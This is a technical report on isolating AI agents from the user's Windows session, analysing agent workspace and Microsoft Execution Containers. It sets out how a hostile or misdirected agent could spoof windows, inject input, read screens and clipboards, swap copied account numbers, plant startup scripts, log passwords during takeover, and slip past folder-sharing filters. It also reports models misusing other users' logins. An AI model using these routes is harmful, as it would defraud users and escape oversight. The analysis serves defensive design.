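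OpenAI and Anthropic give stricter advice to developers who build their own agents. For a deployed service, OpenAI recommends isolated computers or virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. Anthropic's 2025 instructions require a sandboxed environment with a separate virtual X11 display. X11 still lets programs on that display send keystrokes and clicks to one another, but the user's windows, such as a banking site, are not on it, so the agent cannot type into them.

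### Whether injection needs the user's session

All three routes depend on things that Windows holds in the user's session. SendInput has to add to the input that the user's desktop receives, a posted message needs a window on the same desktop, and UI Automation starts from the windows on the desktop where the program runs. The first premise of Microsoft's argument is therefore stronger for input injection than for spoofing, because an agent may be able to show a false prompt with only a chat window.

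In a separate session, the agent also has its own keyboard focus, so the user cannot accidentally redirect its typing by clicking on a payment form. The agent may still type or click in the wrong window, but only in one open in its own session. If the user has signed it in to a bank there, that mistake can still send a payment.

The first premise has an exception where a program in the user's session carries out commands from the agent. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an extension through which ChatGPT can fill in forms in the user's regular Chrome browser, on sites where the user is already signed in. An agent in another session with such a connection could fill in the payment form without sending any keystrokes to the user's desktop. Some applications also let other programs control them directly. Chen gives the example of Microsoft Word, which lets other programs manipulate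 the open document. This is not strictly input injection, but the user ends up with the same altered document. The premise therefore holds for input that the agent sends itself, but whether the agent can act through the user's programs depends on which connections the user and Windows leave in place.

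## Reading the user's screen, clipboard and keystrokes

Injected input tends to leave evidence, such as a wrong amount in a payment form, but an agent can read the bank balance without changing anything on the screen. Once the data has left the computer, the user cannot get it back.

### Two meanings of cross-session leakage

Microsoft lists "cross-session data leakage" among the attacks that session isolation mitigates, where "session" means a Windows session. An agent running on the user's own desktop shares a session with the user's open bank page, so it can read the balance without crossing a session boundary. Moving the agent to another session puts a boundary between them, and cross-session leakage occurs if data still gets across.

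Researchers who study AI agents' memory use the same phrase for conversations. Something a person said in one conversation turns up in another, possibly another customer's, because the service keeps a common memory or cache or because several people share an account. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examines a version involving only one user. An agent might combine an appointment date from one conversation, a booking code from a second and a directory entry from a third, and reveal that the user is going to counselling at a particular clinic. Such inferences occurred with all six memory systems tested.

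*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied leakage between users in a simulated set of apps with 99 users, whose 763 past logins were all put into one shared memory. When an agent began a task for one user, it received the five notes from the memory that best matched the task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included someone else's login. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 arrangements of the memory, and only a separate store for each user stopped the leakage.

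The agents rarely used these logins. A DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described past events, and in 3 of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. So and colleagues then built a deliberately risky case, in which the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented another person's as the user's. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. Adding the name of each login's owner to the notes, with nothing else changed, cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305.

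No attacker was involved. Giving each agent its own Windows session would not have helped, because session isolation addresses only leakage between Windows sessions, and here the shared memory put the login into the text that the model read.

### What a program can read on a shared desktop

A program can capture an image of the desktop it runs on, including other programs' windows. It can also send another program's window a request to draw itself into an image, so it may be able to capture a bank balance even when an expense form covers it.

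A program can read the clipboard just as freely, and can have Windows notify it whenever the contents change. If the user has turned on clipboard history, Windows also keeps up to 25 copied items, so an account number copied in the morning may still be there in the afternoon.

When the user types a password into a bank's page, a screenshot shows only dots, but a keyboard hook installed by another program receives the actual keys. User Interface Privilege Isolation normally does not stop this, just as it does not stop the agent from typing into the browser.

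Window titles reveal less, although a browser's title usually names the page the user is on. Microsoft's *Window Station and Desktop Functions* describes a function that lists the main windows on a given desktop. A sample program from Scorpio Software uses such functions to print the title and program of each window on the desktops in its session.

The sample also shows why a separate desktop within the user's session, like the one OpenAI gave Codex's commands, is a weak barrier to reading. It hides the agent's windows, but a program running under the user's logon normally has permission to open the user's desktop too. Unless some other restriction removes that permission, the program can list the windows there or attach itself to that desktop and capture the screen. A program in another session cannot do this, because it cannot attach to the user's window station.

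An accessibility tree is the structured list of text, buttons and fields that a program provides for screen readers and similar tools. It can include text that isn't visible on screen, such as transactions further down the bank's page. OpenAI's Appshots feature for Mac combines this source with screenshots. It attaches a screenshot of the front window to a chat, along with "any text the app makes available".

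Programs also keep data outside their windows, for example in shared memory, a block of memory that several programs can open by name. The name normally works only within one session, but a program with the right privilege can create a global name that works in every session. An access list then determines who may open the block. Temporary files are a more ordinary risk. When the user opens a bank statement from the browser, a copy may remain in their profile's temporary folder, where any program running under their account can read it.

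The table shows the level at which Windows limits access to each of these channels and some others, and whether moving the agent to a new session is enough to remove its access or whether it also needs a new account.

| What the agent could read | Windows limits access by | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen contents | Desktop | New session |
| Window titles and accessibility trees | Desktop | New session |
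| Keystrokes, through a hook | Desktop | New session |
| Current clipboard | Window station | New session |
| Shared memory with an ordinary name | Session | New session |
| Clipboard history | Account | New account |
| Temporary files and other files in the user's profile | Account | New account |
| The working memory of the user's programs | Account | New account |
| Shared memory with a global name | Machine, subject to its access list | Neither |
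| Folders open to every signed-in account | Machine | Neither |
| Names of running programs | Machine | Neither |
| Programs that accept local network connections | Machine | Neither |

### Screenshots sent to a remote model

An agent that relies on screenshots captures the screen to find controls such as the "Submit" button, whereas spyware does so to collect data. The agent usually sends these screenshots to a model on the vendor's servers.

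Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a cycle in which the developer's application sends the user's request to Claude, which replies with actions such as taking a screenshot, clicking at certain coordinates or typing text. The application carries out the actions and returns the results, including each screenshot as an image. Claude typically ends a group of actions with another screenshot to see what happened, and the application can add one if Claude does not. This repeats until the task is finished, so processing a month of receipts can easily produce dozens of images.

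Even when an agent works correctly, with no planted instructions and no aims of its own, its screenshots send the vendor any private information on the screen. This could be a bank balance, or a message that pops up as a notification while the agent is looking for a button.

Anthropic warns users that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the apps it may use, including other people's private information, and advises closing sensitive files and apps first. Anthropic can also keep a browser window out of Claude's view if the user has not approved it. On Windows, Codex takes screenshots of the active desktop, according to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026). OpenAI tells Mac users that Codex may process visible content in the target app and can interact with the clipboard. It also advises keeping sensitive apps closed unless the task requires them. This advice is sensible, but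 it relies on users remembering what they have open before every task and not needing a sensitive app, such as a banking app, while the agent works.

How long a vendor keeps the images depends on the product and the model. According to *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, which covers commercial products, Anthropic deletes screenshots within 30 days by default. Business customers can arrange for Anthropic to store no prompts or responses after it returns an answer, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists computer use among the eligible features. But Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models unless it expressly authorizes an exception, and consumer plans are not eligible for the arrangement. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a chat, the company may keep it for up to two years regardless of the arrangement.

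OpenAI applies the user's ChatGPT data controls to the screenshots that Codex takes. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, deleting a chat schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI keeps it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the account. The 30 days therefore start when the user deletes the chat, not when the agent takes the screenshot. With *ChatGPT agent*, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, screenshots remained until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then had up to 90 days to remove them.

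These limits apply only after the vendor has received the balance. A separate session can prevent the balance from being sent, because the agent's screenshots show only its own desktop. The receipts and the expense form still go to the model, since the agent needs to see them.

OpenAI's cloud browser separates the agent from the user's session further by running on another computer. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that it does not use the open tabs, cookies or saved passwords of the user's own browser. When a website requires a password, the user enters it in a secure form that sends it directly to the remote browser without showing it to the model. But if the user signs in to their bank there, the model can see the balance. Isolation determines what the agent can see, but the agent still sends what it sees to the vendor.

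### What a new account closes and what stays open

The first premise of Microsoft's argument holds for the screen, the current clipboard and keystrokes. Windows keeps them in the user's session, and an agent in another session cannot read them unless the user or Windows passes them on, for instance through a shared clipboard.

A new session would achieve much less if the agent still ran under the user's account. The agent could not take a screenshot of the bank's page, but it could open a downloaded statement or read the balance from the browser's memory. Windows normally grants access to files and process memory by account, regardless of session.

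Features that record the user's activity make it more important which account an agent runs under, because they save what was on the screen as files. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an earlier feature that created memories from screen captures and stored the captures temporarily on the user's computer. A newer Mac feature, Computer History, takes no screenshots but saves its memories as plain text. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that these files are not encrypted and that other programs under the same macOS account may be able to read them. An agent that can read them could learn what the user did earlier without having seen the screen.

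Microsoft's session isolation runs the agent under a separate account, which closes most of these channels. The agent workspace, a preview feature, already works this way. Its agent accounts have only limited access to the user's profile folder, apart from certain folders that the user can agree to share (Microsoft, 2025).

Agent accounts can still open any folder that is open to all signed-in accounts, such as the public user profiles. This normally includes folders the user creates directly on the C: drive. If the user saves a bank statement in one of these, the agent can read it from its own session and account, though it could not read the same file in the user's private folders.

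The agent can also list the names of programs running in other sessions. This may reveal that the user has tax software open, but not what they have entered in it.

Programs that accept network connections from the same computer can expose much more. Developers often run test websites this way, and some browsers accept debugging commands over a local connection if someone has turned that feature on. Windows does not normally restrict such connections to one session or account, so if the program does not check who is connecting, an agent with no access to the user's desktop could read customer records from a test website or the pages open in the browser.

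The first premise does not cover these last channels, because Windows never confined their data to the user's session. They expose less than a shared desktop does, and on many computers they will contain nothing private. But someone has to close them one by one, by moving a file, changing a folder's permissions or making a local service require a password.

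## How Windows separates an agent from the user's desktop

To keep an agent away from the user's bank page, a developer can run the agent's programs on another desktop, restrict their use of windows and the clipboard, or run them in another session under another account. The stronger options take more work to set up, and some settings leave the agent unable to click or type.

### A private desktop in the user's session

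An ordinary program can create an additional desktop inside WinSta0, the user's window station, and start other programs on it. This requires neither a second account nor administrator rights. In 2026, OpenAI used a separate desktop for Codex's sandboxed commands because of the risk of spoofing and interference with the user's windows.

When an agent runs a command on a separate desktop, the user cannot see any false window the command opens, and the command's messages and hooks cannot reach the user's windows. SendInput also fails, because Windows accepts inserted keystrokes only from programs on the desktop that is receiving the user's input.

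That rule also hinders an agent that works through the screen. If the expense form is on a private desktop, the agent cannot type into it with SendInput while the user's desktop has the keyboard and mouse. It would have to post messages, which some programs ignore, or use UI Automation, which some programs support poorly. A private desktop is therefore better for running commands than for clicking and typing.

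The private desktop and the user's desktop share a clipboard because it belongs to the window station that contains them both. A command on the private desktop can read or replace what the user copies. The two desktops also share the window station's table of short strings and the session's names for shared memory. A command that runs under the user's account without further restrictions can also access the user's files.

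The private desktop also does not confine a program. As the previous section explained, a program running under the user's logon can normally open the ordinary desktop and capture the screen from there. It can also show the user its own desktop by calling the Windows function SwitchDesktop, which displays a desktop from the user's window station and directs keyboard input to it. A malicious command could draw a full-screen copy of the Windows sign-in screen, switch the display to it and wait for the password. The user would see no browser frame or taskbar that might reveal the imitation, although pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del would still bring up the genuine Winlogon desktop.

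A private desktop therefore needs other restrictions that deny the program permission to open the user's desktop or change which desktop is displayed. Codex's commands were already running in a sandbox when OpenAI moved them to a private desktop.

### Limits on a process's use of windows and the clipboard

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) can apply restrictions of this kind. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), published on Origin's research blog, analyses its source code. MXC reads a policy, which is a structured text file listing the files, network destinations and interface features a program may use. It then chooses one of several kinds of container and translates the policy into restrictions the operating system can enforce.

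The default container on Windows is the process container, which runs in the user's session. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, where a developer is waiting for results, and GitHub's command-line version of Copilot uses it to constrain the code its model generates.

A process container is built on an AppContainer, a Windows mechanism that gives a program its own identity with almost no access. The program cannot open a bank statement in the user's Documents folder, for example, unless the policy grants access to it. MXC also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables, the named settings that a program usually inherits from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords for online services in these variables, so a fresh set keeps those passwords from the program.

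For the interface, MXC uses a Job Object, which groups processes so that Windows can apply the same limits to all of them. Holmwood's analysis shows ten such limits. The ones that bear most directly on the three attacks are these:

| Limit | What a process in the job can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Outside interface objects | Use windows and menus that belong to programs outside the job, or hook those programs |
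| Clipboard reading | Read what the user or another program has copied |
| Clipboard writing | Replace what is on the clipboard |
| Input injection | Insert keystrokes and clicks |
| Desktop switching | Create a desktop or put one on the display |
| Shared strings | Use the table of short strings that other programs use |

The other restrictions stop a process from changing display settings, system settings or the input method, and from signing the user out or shutting the computer down.

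MXC represents each limit as one bit in a number. It creates the process in a suspended state and attaches the Job Object with that number before letting it run, because otherwise the program could read the clipboard before the limits applied. Newer versions of Windows have a function that accepts the whole policy in one call and sets up the container, and MXC uses it where available. The interface limits are the same either way.

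Older versions of Windows do not recognise the limits on input injection and input methods, so MXC removes those two bits to keep Windows from rejecting the whole request. A developer who asks MXC to block injection may therefore get a process without that protection. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives Windows 11 24H2 as the oldest version that Microsoft supports for process containers and advises developers to test on the exact version they will use.

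By default, MXC denies access to the clipboard and to input injection, and disables the graphical interface. To do this, it has Windows block all calls from the process to Win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows, input and drawing. The process then cannot draw a fake window, send a click or take a screenshot, even if Windows lacks the newer injection limit. The block also keeps an attacker from exploiting bugs in Win32k, which is a large body of code that runs with the highest privileges.

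#### Why an agent that clicks needs weaker limits

An agent that fills in forms on the screen cannot work under the Win32k block, because finding a window, capturing its image and inserting a click all require Win32k. Some programs that show only text need Win32k too. According to the documentation of Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, Windows PowerShell does not work unless the developer allows graphical calls. Many agents that never use the graphical interface will therefore also run without the strictest setting.

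Once the developer lifts the block, the protection from the other limits varies by attack. The limit on outside interface objects is effective against window messages. The agent can still send messages to a browser it started inside its own job, but not to the browser where the user is paying a bill. Close, Karp and Stiegler chose the same kind of restriction in 2005 to stop programs from attacking one another.

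SendInput needs a separate limit because it does not specify which window receives the input. If a developer lets the agent use it, the expense total can again end up in the bank's payment form, but blocking it leaves the agent with only the less reliable routes.

None of the ten limits stops a process from opening its own window on the user's desktop, so once graphical calls are available, the agent can show the user a false login page. The limits also don't specifically cover screen capture, so a screenshot of the whole desktop could still include the bank balance unless the container's other restrictions prevent it.

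A private desktop would help with both problems, and the limit on desktop switching would stop a program from displaying that desktop. But the agent would again be on a desktop that does not receive input, where SendInput fails.

Developers can avoid part of this conflict by containing only some of the agent. In its announcement of the October release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft offers MXC for model-generated code, plugins and tools as well as for whole agents. An agent's clicking tool could run outside the container while the programs the model writes run inside it with no graphical access. A program that called SendInput to get around the agent maker's rules on browsers would then fail. But the container would not restrict the clicking tool, so only the maker's own checks would stop it from clicking in the bank's window.

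Microsoft keeps the policy outside the agent's control, so the agent cannot grant itself access to the clipboard to make a task easier. The developer can still get the policy wrong. MXC has an audit mode that records what a program tries to use, so that the developer can write a policy that allows what it needs. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) points out that this mode effectively switches the sandbox off, so it is safe only with code that the developer already trusts. Audit mode also suits agents poorly, because the code an agent writes one day may need different access from the code it writes the next.

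### The agent workspace

In principle, session isolation lets an agent click while staying contained, because the agent gets its own desktop and input. Microsoft first described such an arrangement for agents, called the agent workspace, on October 16, 2025. That November, it began a gradual rollout to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

Windows creates a separate account for each agent, and the agent works in its own session while the user continues in theirs. The setting that enables this is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft says this approach is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, and that memory and processor use vary with the agent's activity.

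The agent can use programs that an administrator has installed for all users, but by default it can't use those installed for only one person. Suppose both the user and the expense agent open the same browser. Because the browser normally keeps cookies and saved passwords in each user's profile, the agent's copy starts without the user's bank login. It also has no login to the employer's expense system, so someone has to give the agent one.

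Known problems in the preview show that Windows treats the agent as another user. While an agent is active, a user who tries to shut down may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC", which normally appears when another person is signed in. On some company computers, management software also created profiles for agent accounts and left them in the Users folder after the agent had finished. These faults are minor, but the leftover profiles show that accounts made for one task need to be removed reliably.

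A separate account also helps after something has gone wrong. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) explains that Windows attributes everything done in the workspace to the agent's identity. If a spreadsheet in a shared folder changes overnight, the record can show whether the agent's account or the user's account changed it. If both used the same account, the record could not distinguish between them. The record does not show why the agent acted, so the entries could be the same whether the agent misread a receipt or followed an instruction planted in one.

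Microsoft cautiously describes the workspace as "limiting" what the agent can see of the user's desktop activity, and says it will add stricter rules for agent accounts in stages. The preview also lets agents request access to common folders such as Documents, which the next section covers.

### How an MXC isolation session runs

MXC offers any developer session isolation through a feature its code calls an isolation session. Microsoft recommends it for work that involves many long-running processes or needs its own desktop for automation. Holmwood traced an isolation session through the code as it stood in June 2026. For the expense agent, the session would run as follows.

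1. MXC registers the application that is launching the agent with the Windows component that manages isolation sessions. If the component is missing or switched off, MXC reports that the service is unavailable.
2. It asks Windows to create a new user account for the agent. Windows chooses the account's name.
3. It shares the folders that the developer has requested, such as the folder of receipts, because the new account has no access to the user's own folders.
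4. It starts the session.
5. It runs the agent's program there under the new account. MXC connects the program's text input, output and error messages to its own, so the launching application can exchange text with the program across the session boundary.
6. When the work is finished, it stops the session.
7. It removes the agent's account. It leaves the registration from the first step in place, because the application's other isolation sessions may still depend on it.

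A developer can repeat the fifth step before stopping the session, which avoids setting up a new account for every batch of receipts. However, files that one task saves in the agent's profile may still be there for the next, so tasks that should not see each other's data need separate accounts.

An organisation can give the agent an identity from Entra, Microsoft's cloud service for managing accounts. MXC then passes a short-lived sign-in token to Windows without storing it, and masks the token in its diagnostic output. This lets administrators manage the agent centrally, but Windows still provides the separation on the computer.

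### What the separate account does, and what was undocumented

The separate account protects most of the user's profile folder. By default, it also keeps the agent out of the user's section of the registry, where Windows and many programs store settings. The agent lacks the user's logon token, the record Windows uses to decide what a process may do.

The agent cannot use the user's encryption keys either. Programs can use a Windows service called DPAPI to encrypt passwords and other secrets so that only the account that encrypted them can decrypt them. If a file of saved passwords encrypted this way ended up in a folder the agent can read, the agent could copy the file but could not use DPAPI to decrypt it.

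These protections do not depend on the clipboard and injection settings described earlier. In the June code, when MXC started a process in an isolation session, it passed on only the program's text streams, working folder, time limit and environment variables, and did not add the Job Object limits. Windows itself therefore had to be keeping the two clipboards separate, which it does by giving each session its own window station. Programs inside the agent's session could still read that session's clipboard and send input to one another, as an agent needs to do when filling in a form.

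Holmwood found two important matters undocumented: the agent account's level of privilege, and how the component that creates the account and session works. MXC did not set the privilege level, and its code did not show whether Windows created an ordinary account, with access to everything open to all users, or a more restricted one. Microsoft had published MXC's code but had not yet released the component, so Holmwood could confirm that the agent would run under another account, but not how Windows would set up the session around it.

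The missing detail about privilege matters because an administrator account, unlike an ordinary one, can start a program in another person's session, for instance by installing a service that starts it on the user's desktop. If the agent account had administrator rights, an agent could use them to leave its session without exploiting any flaw in Windows.

Under Microsoft's principles for agents on Windows, an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it, "including administrative rights". This rules out an administrator agent working for a standard user, but not clearly one working for an administrator, as many people are on their home computers. Microsoft's separate commitment to give agents only the rights they need suggests that this should not be allowed either. Both statements concern how Windows should treat agents, and they do not fill the gap in the June code.

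### What Microsoft has released

MXC appeared as an early preview on June 2, 2026. Microsoft limited the first release of session isolation to non-interactive sessions but did not define the term in its post. It probably means sessions without a screen or input devices that a person can use, which would fit the exchange of text that Holmwood found in the code. Such a session is enough for an agent that runs commands and edits files. The expense agent may not be able to use the first release, because it needs a working desktop where it can see and click a form. The older agent workspace preview offered such a desktop.

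In MXC's public code repository, Microsoft classed isolation sessions as experimental and required a test version of Windows to run them. It also warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", because some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive. Microsoft said it intended to correct them before releasing the software more widely.

On October 7, 2026, Microsoft made MXC generally available and released version 1.0 of its developer kit. Sources differ on whether general availability covers session isolation. Spcnet.it, writing in late October, lists isolation sessions among the Windows options and marks only two types of lightweight virtual machine as experimental. Crabbox's undated documentation labels everything except the process container experimental and the isolation session a preview, but it may describe an earlier version. Millward (2026),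 in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that companies will soon be able to manage MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, but mentions this support only for process containers.

By late November, Microsoft was promoting MXC to developers for both "process isolation and session containment". Session isolation is therefore part of what Microsoft offers, but Microsoft may not support it as fully as the process container. Microsoft does not say on the developer page whether the sessions can be interactive, so the limit announced in June may still apply.

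It is also unclear whether the repository's warning still applies, because it described the preview and Microsoft may have dropped it on general release. But making software generally available for production use does not commit Microsoft to treating a bypass as a vulnerability, as calling it a security boundary would. CodeReport Global therefore tells developers not to take general availability as a security certification.

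The warning does not necessarily contradict Russinovich, who in 2007 used accounts in separate sessions as his example of a security boundary. Windows may keep two accounts apart reliably while MXC generates a policy that gives one of them too much access to the other's files. An overly permissive policy affects the user in much the same way as a broken boundary, but is easier for an attacker to exploit.

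### Testing the second premise

The second premise of Microsoft's argument is that a process running in another session, under another account, cannot reach the user's desktop, input, clipboard or screen. The table compares this arrangement with weaker ones, assuming that the agent has no administrator rights, Windows works as designed, and nobody has shared any of the user's resources with the agent.

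| What the agent tries to do | Private desktop, same account | Process container, graphics allowed | Process container, graphics blocked | Separate session and account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user a false window | Possible if it switches the display | Possible | Blocked | Blocked, except perhaps a simple message box |
| Send input to the user's programs | Possible if it opens the user's desktop | Blocked if Windows supports the injection limit | Blocked | Blocked |
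| Capture the user's screen | Possible if it opens the user's desktop | No specific limit | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read or replace the user's clipboard | Possible | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read the user's private files | Possible | Only those the policy allows | Only those the policy allows | Blocked |
| Click and type to do its own job | Only by messages or UI Automation | Only in its own programs, without SendInput | Not possible | Possible if the session has a working desktop |

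A process container with graphics blocked also stops all three attacks, so it is a good choice for an agent that only runs commands. Only a separate session can stop them while letting the agent use a mouse and keyboard freely.

Session isolation relies on rules that Windows applied to sessions long before agents existed. A process cannot attach to a window station in another session, so it cannot access the clipboard or desktops which that window station contains. SendInput can inject input only into the caller's own session.

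Session isolation has one small exception for spoofing, the Windows function WTSSendMessage, which displays a message box in another session with a title and text that the sender chooses. Windows provides it so that services and administrators can notify signed-in users, and the sender needs permission to use it. An agent account with that permission could show the user a box titled "Your bank" with a false warning and a telephone number. The box has only standard buttons, so it cannot collect a password or cover the bank's page convincingly. Microsoft could prevent this by denying the permission to agent accounts.

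The agent account's privileges are the larger uncertainty, because the premise fails if the agent can act as an administrator. For an ordinary account, the premise accurately describes how Windows is meant to work. The fourth premise addresses whether the boundary withstands someone looking for flaws in it.

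## What is shared back so that the agent can work and be supervised

The third premise of Microsoft's argument is that nothing shared back with the agent reopens access to the user's session. The agent needs some of the user's files, such as the receipts for filing the expenses, and the user needs a way to watch the agent, correct it and approve what it does. Many isolated environments also share a clipboard.

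### Personal folders

Early in the agent workspace preview, once an administrator had turned the feature on, an agent that needed the user's files got read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos folders, according to Microsoft. The administrator could limit this access only by turning the whole feature off.

In preview builds from December 2025 onwards (26100.7344 and later), Windows by default asks the user for consent when an agent requests access to the six folders. Each agent has a settings page with three choices: always allow, ask every time or never allow. Permission applies to only one agent, but it must cover all six folders or none, as Mills (2026) points out in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*.

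The user can therefore approve or refuse an agent but cannot choose which files it can access. If the receipts are in Documents, approving the request also opens Downloads, where browsers usually save bank statements. An agent that cannot see the balance on the user's screen can still read it in a statement, so this access restores much of what the agent could have learned by spying on the screen. Microsoft's own principles call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six folders falls well short of that. Even if the user chooses "never allow", the agent can still use the folders open to every signed-in account, because the consent setting does not cover them.

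Users of Copilot Actions, the Microsoft agent that uses the workspace, can also give it narrower access by attaching a particular file or folder to a task, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025). The folder of receipts would be enough for the expense agent.

### When a shared folder includes too much

MXC lets a developer name the folders to share with an isolation session, so the grant can be as small as one folder. But Holmwood found a comment in the June 2026 code describing a serious problem with sharing large folders. When MXC shared a folder, Windows added the agent's account to the folder's access list and applied the same permission to everything beneath it. This is convenient for a folder of receipts, but sharing the top level of the C: drive could give the agent access to most of the files on the computer. The comment called the effect "catastrophic" for drive roots,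 the Windows folder, the folder that holds all user profiles, and the folders for installed programs and their shared data.

As a stopgap, MXC's developers added a filter that silently drops requests to share those folders. It compares the text of each path with a fixed list, so it misses some other ways of writing the same location, such as the short name PROGRA~1 for Program Files, a network path, or a link to a listed folder. According to the comment, the application making the request would have to use these spellings deliberately. A link is the most worrying case, because an agent that can write to a shared folder might create one there and wait for the application to share it.

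The list Holmwood describes also leaves out the individual user's profile. A careless developer could share the whole profile, including the browser's data, without triggering the filter. The developer also could not share a folder and exclude part of it, because Microsoft had not yet added support for denied paths on Windows.

According to the comment, the proper fix belongs in Windows, and the developers can delete the filter once Windows has it. Microsoft has since released version 1.0 of MXC's developer kit, so the filter may already have been deleted.

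### Files the agent writes

Write access also lets an attack reach the user's session. A file that the agent saves in a shared folder does nothing until the user opens it, but it then opens in the user's session and under the user's account. A web page can show a copy of a bank's login page in the user's browser. A program, or a shortcut that starts one, can draw windows, send keystrokes and read the clipboard like anything else the user runs, which makes UI spoofing, input injection and data leakage possible again.

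The Desktop folder is particularly awkward to share because Windows displays its contents as icons on the user's screen. An agent with write access could add a fake browser shortcut, with the real browser's name and icon, even though it cannot draw a window on that desktop. Sharing Documents poses a different problem for developers, because the command-line program PowerShell looks there for a startup script and runs it at each launch if its settings allow scripts. An agent could change that script, and the user would then run it just by opening PowerShell.

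Windows Sandbox runs untrusted programs in a temporary virtual machine. Microsoft warns that apps in the sandbox can compromise files in shared folders, and that those files may affect the user's computer. Shared folders are still writable unless the configuration makes them read-only. Windows warns people before they open some downloaded files, but the warning depends on a mark that the downloading program adds, and a file the agent creates itself may not have that mark.

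Read-only access closes this route. The expense agent submits its claim on the employer's website, so it doesn't need to change the receipts. *Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of a coding agent that may read a server's configuration but not modify it, even if the agent judges that changing it would be the fastest way to finish. An agent that has to produce a document could save it in a separate folder, and the user could treat anything in that folder as cautiously as an email attachment.

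### Agent connectors

An agent may also reach files through an agent connector, a small program that gives it access to an app or a system tool. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. According to Microsoft, Windows by default runs the connectors listed in its registry in an agent session, where they cannot directly use the user's windows, settings or saved credentials.

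Contained connectors can still request the user's files, and the user's consent applies to the host app, which is the program that the user interacts with and that calls the connectors. Suppose the user's expense app has one connector that reads receipts and another that converts currencies. If the user lets the first one read their files, the second can read them too. A contained connector can also use the internet, so a malicious currency converter could send the files to its maker.

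Some connectors, including those distributed as MCP bundles, cannot run in an agent session. Windows has a setting, intended for testing, that lets connectors run with reduced protections. A connector that runs in the user's session can act there at the agent's request, much as ChatGPT's Chrome extension can.

### The clipboard

Windows gives each session its own clipboard, and keeping them apart protects whatever the user copies. But it also stops the user from pasting a cost code into the agent's expense form, so software that displays an isolated desktop often copies clipboard contents in both directions. Microsoft says Windows Sandbox does this by default and that a policy can turn it off. Tenable's *101.1 (L1) Ensure 'Allow Clipboard Redirection' is set to 'Not allowed'* recommends that organisations turn it off.

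The default also matters for agents, because MXC can use Windows Sandbox as a container. Holmwood found that the configuration file MXC generated for Windows Sandbox had settings for graphics and networking but none for the clipboard, so the clipboard was probably shared.

A shared clipboard makes both clipboard accidents in the expense example possible again. A hostile agent could do worse: it could wait until the user copies a payee's account number, then replace it with an attacker's. The user would then paste the attacker's number into the bank's form. This is not input injection, since the user presses the keys, but the payment still goes to the wrong account. The agent also receives things the user never meant to share, such as a password copied from a password manager.

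Sharing in one direction removes only some of these risks. Microsoft lets administrators of remote desktops restrict the clipboard to one direction and choose which types of data people can copy (Microsoft, 2024). The better direction depends on what the user most needs to protect. For Application Guard, a Windows feature that opens untrusted websites in a container, Tenable's *CIS MS Windows 10 Enterprise Level 1 Next Generation v1.5.0.audit* states that a compromised container could read sensitive information from the user's clipboard, and that the risk is lower if data can be copied only from the container to the user's computer.

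Sharing the clipboard only from the agent to the user prevents leakage, but if the agent's copies automatically replace the user's, the agent can still swap an account number the user has copied. Sharing only from the user to the agent prevents the swap but exposes everything the user copies. Restricting the clipboard to text would keep out files and images, but not account numbers and passwords, which are text.

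A safer design would transfer an item only when the user asks. The user would copy the cost code, then press one button to send it to the agent or another to fetch something back. The agent would see only the items sent to it, and it could not change the user's clipboard just before a paste. The user might still fetch a wrong number, but would know where it came from. A preview of a newer Windows Sandbox client partly supports this. According to *Enable or Disable Share Host Folders with Windows Sandbox in Windows 11*, it introduces clipboard redirection at run time, which should let a user turn sharing on for one item and then off again.

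People will tolerate only so much inconvenience. In a comment on a post by Microsoft (2025), a customer complained that copying and pasting had become unreliable on Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers in Microsoft's data centres, after new security settings took effect. The customer had already added settings to override the new ones.

### Watching the agent and taking over

According to Microsoft, the user can follow the agent's progress in the agent workspace and take control at any time. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* notes that the user can also minimise the app and do something else while Copilot works.

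A view that only displays the agent's desktop gives the agent no access to the user's desktop. It does make some spoofing possible again, because the agent can draw a false "claim approved" page inside the view. When the user takes over, their keystrokes and clicks also go into the agent's session.

A user may take over from an agent to sign in. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes a service in which agents work on Cloud PCs. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* reports that users can take control to enter credentials and then return it to the agent.

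Suppose the expense agent reaches the employer's login page and the user takes over to type the password. The keystrokes go from the user's session to the agent's desktop, where the browser and any other program that has installed a keyboard hook receive them. If the agent can write and run code, it could have created such a program itself. After the login, the agent's browser keeps the cookie that shows the user is signed in, and it may save the password too. When the user hands back control, the agent continues with the user's access to the expense system.

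This is what the user wanted if the agent behaves well, but a hostile agent now has the password as well as the access. OpenAI's cloud browser takes the password through a separate form, which keeps it from the model, but the agent still controls the logged-in browser.

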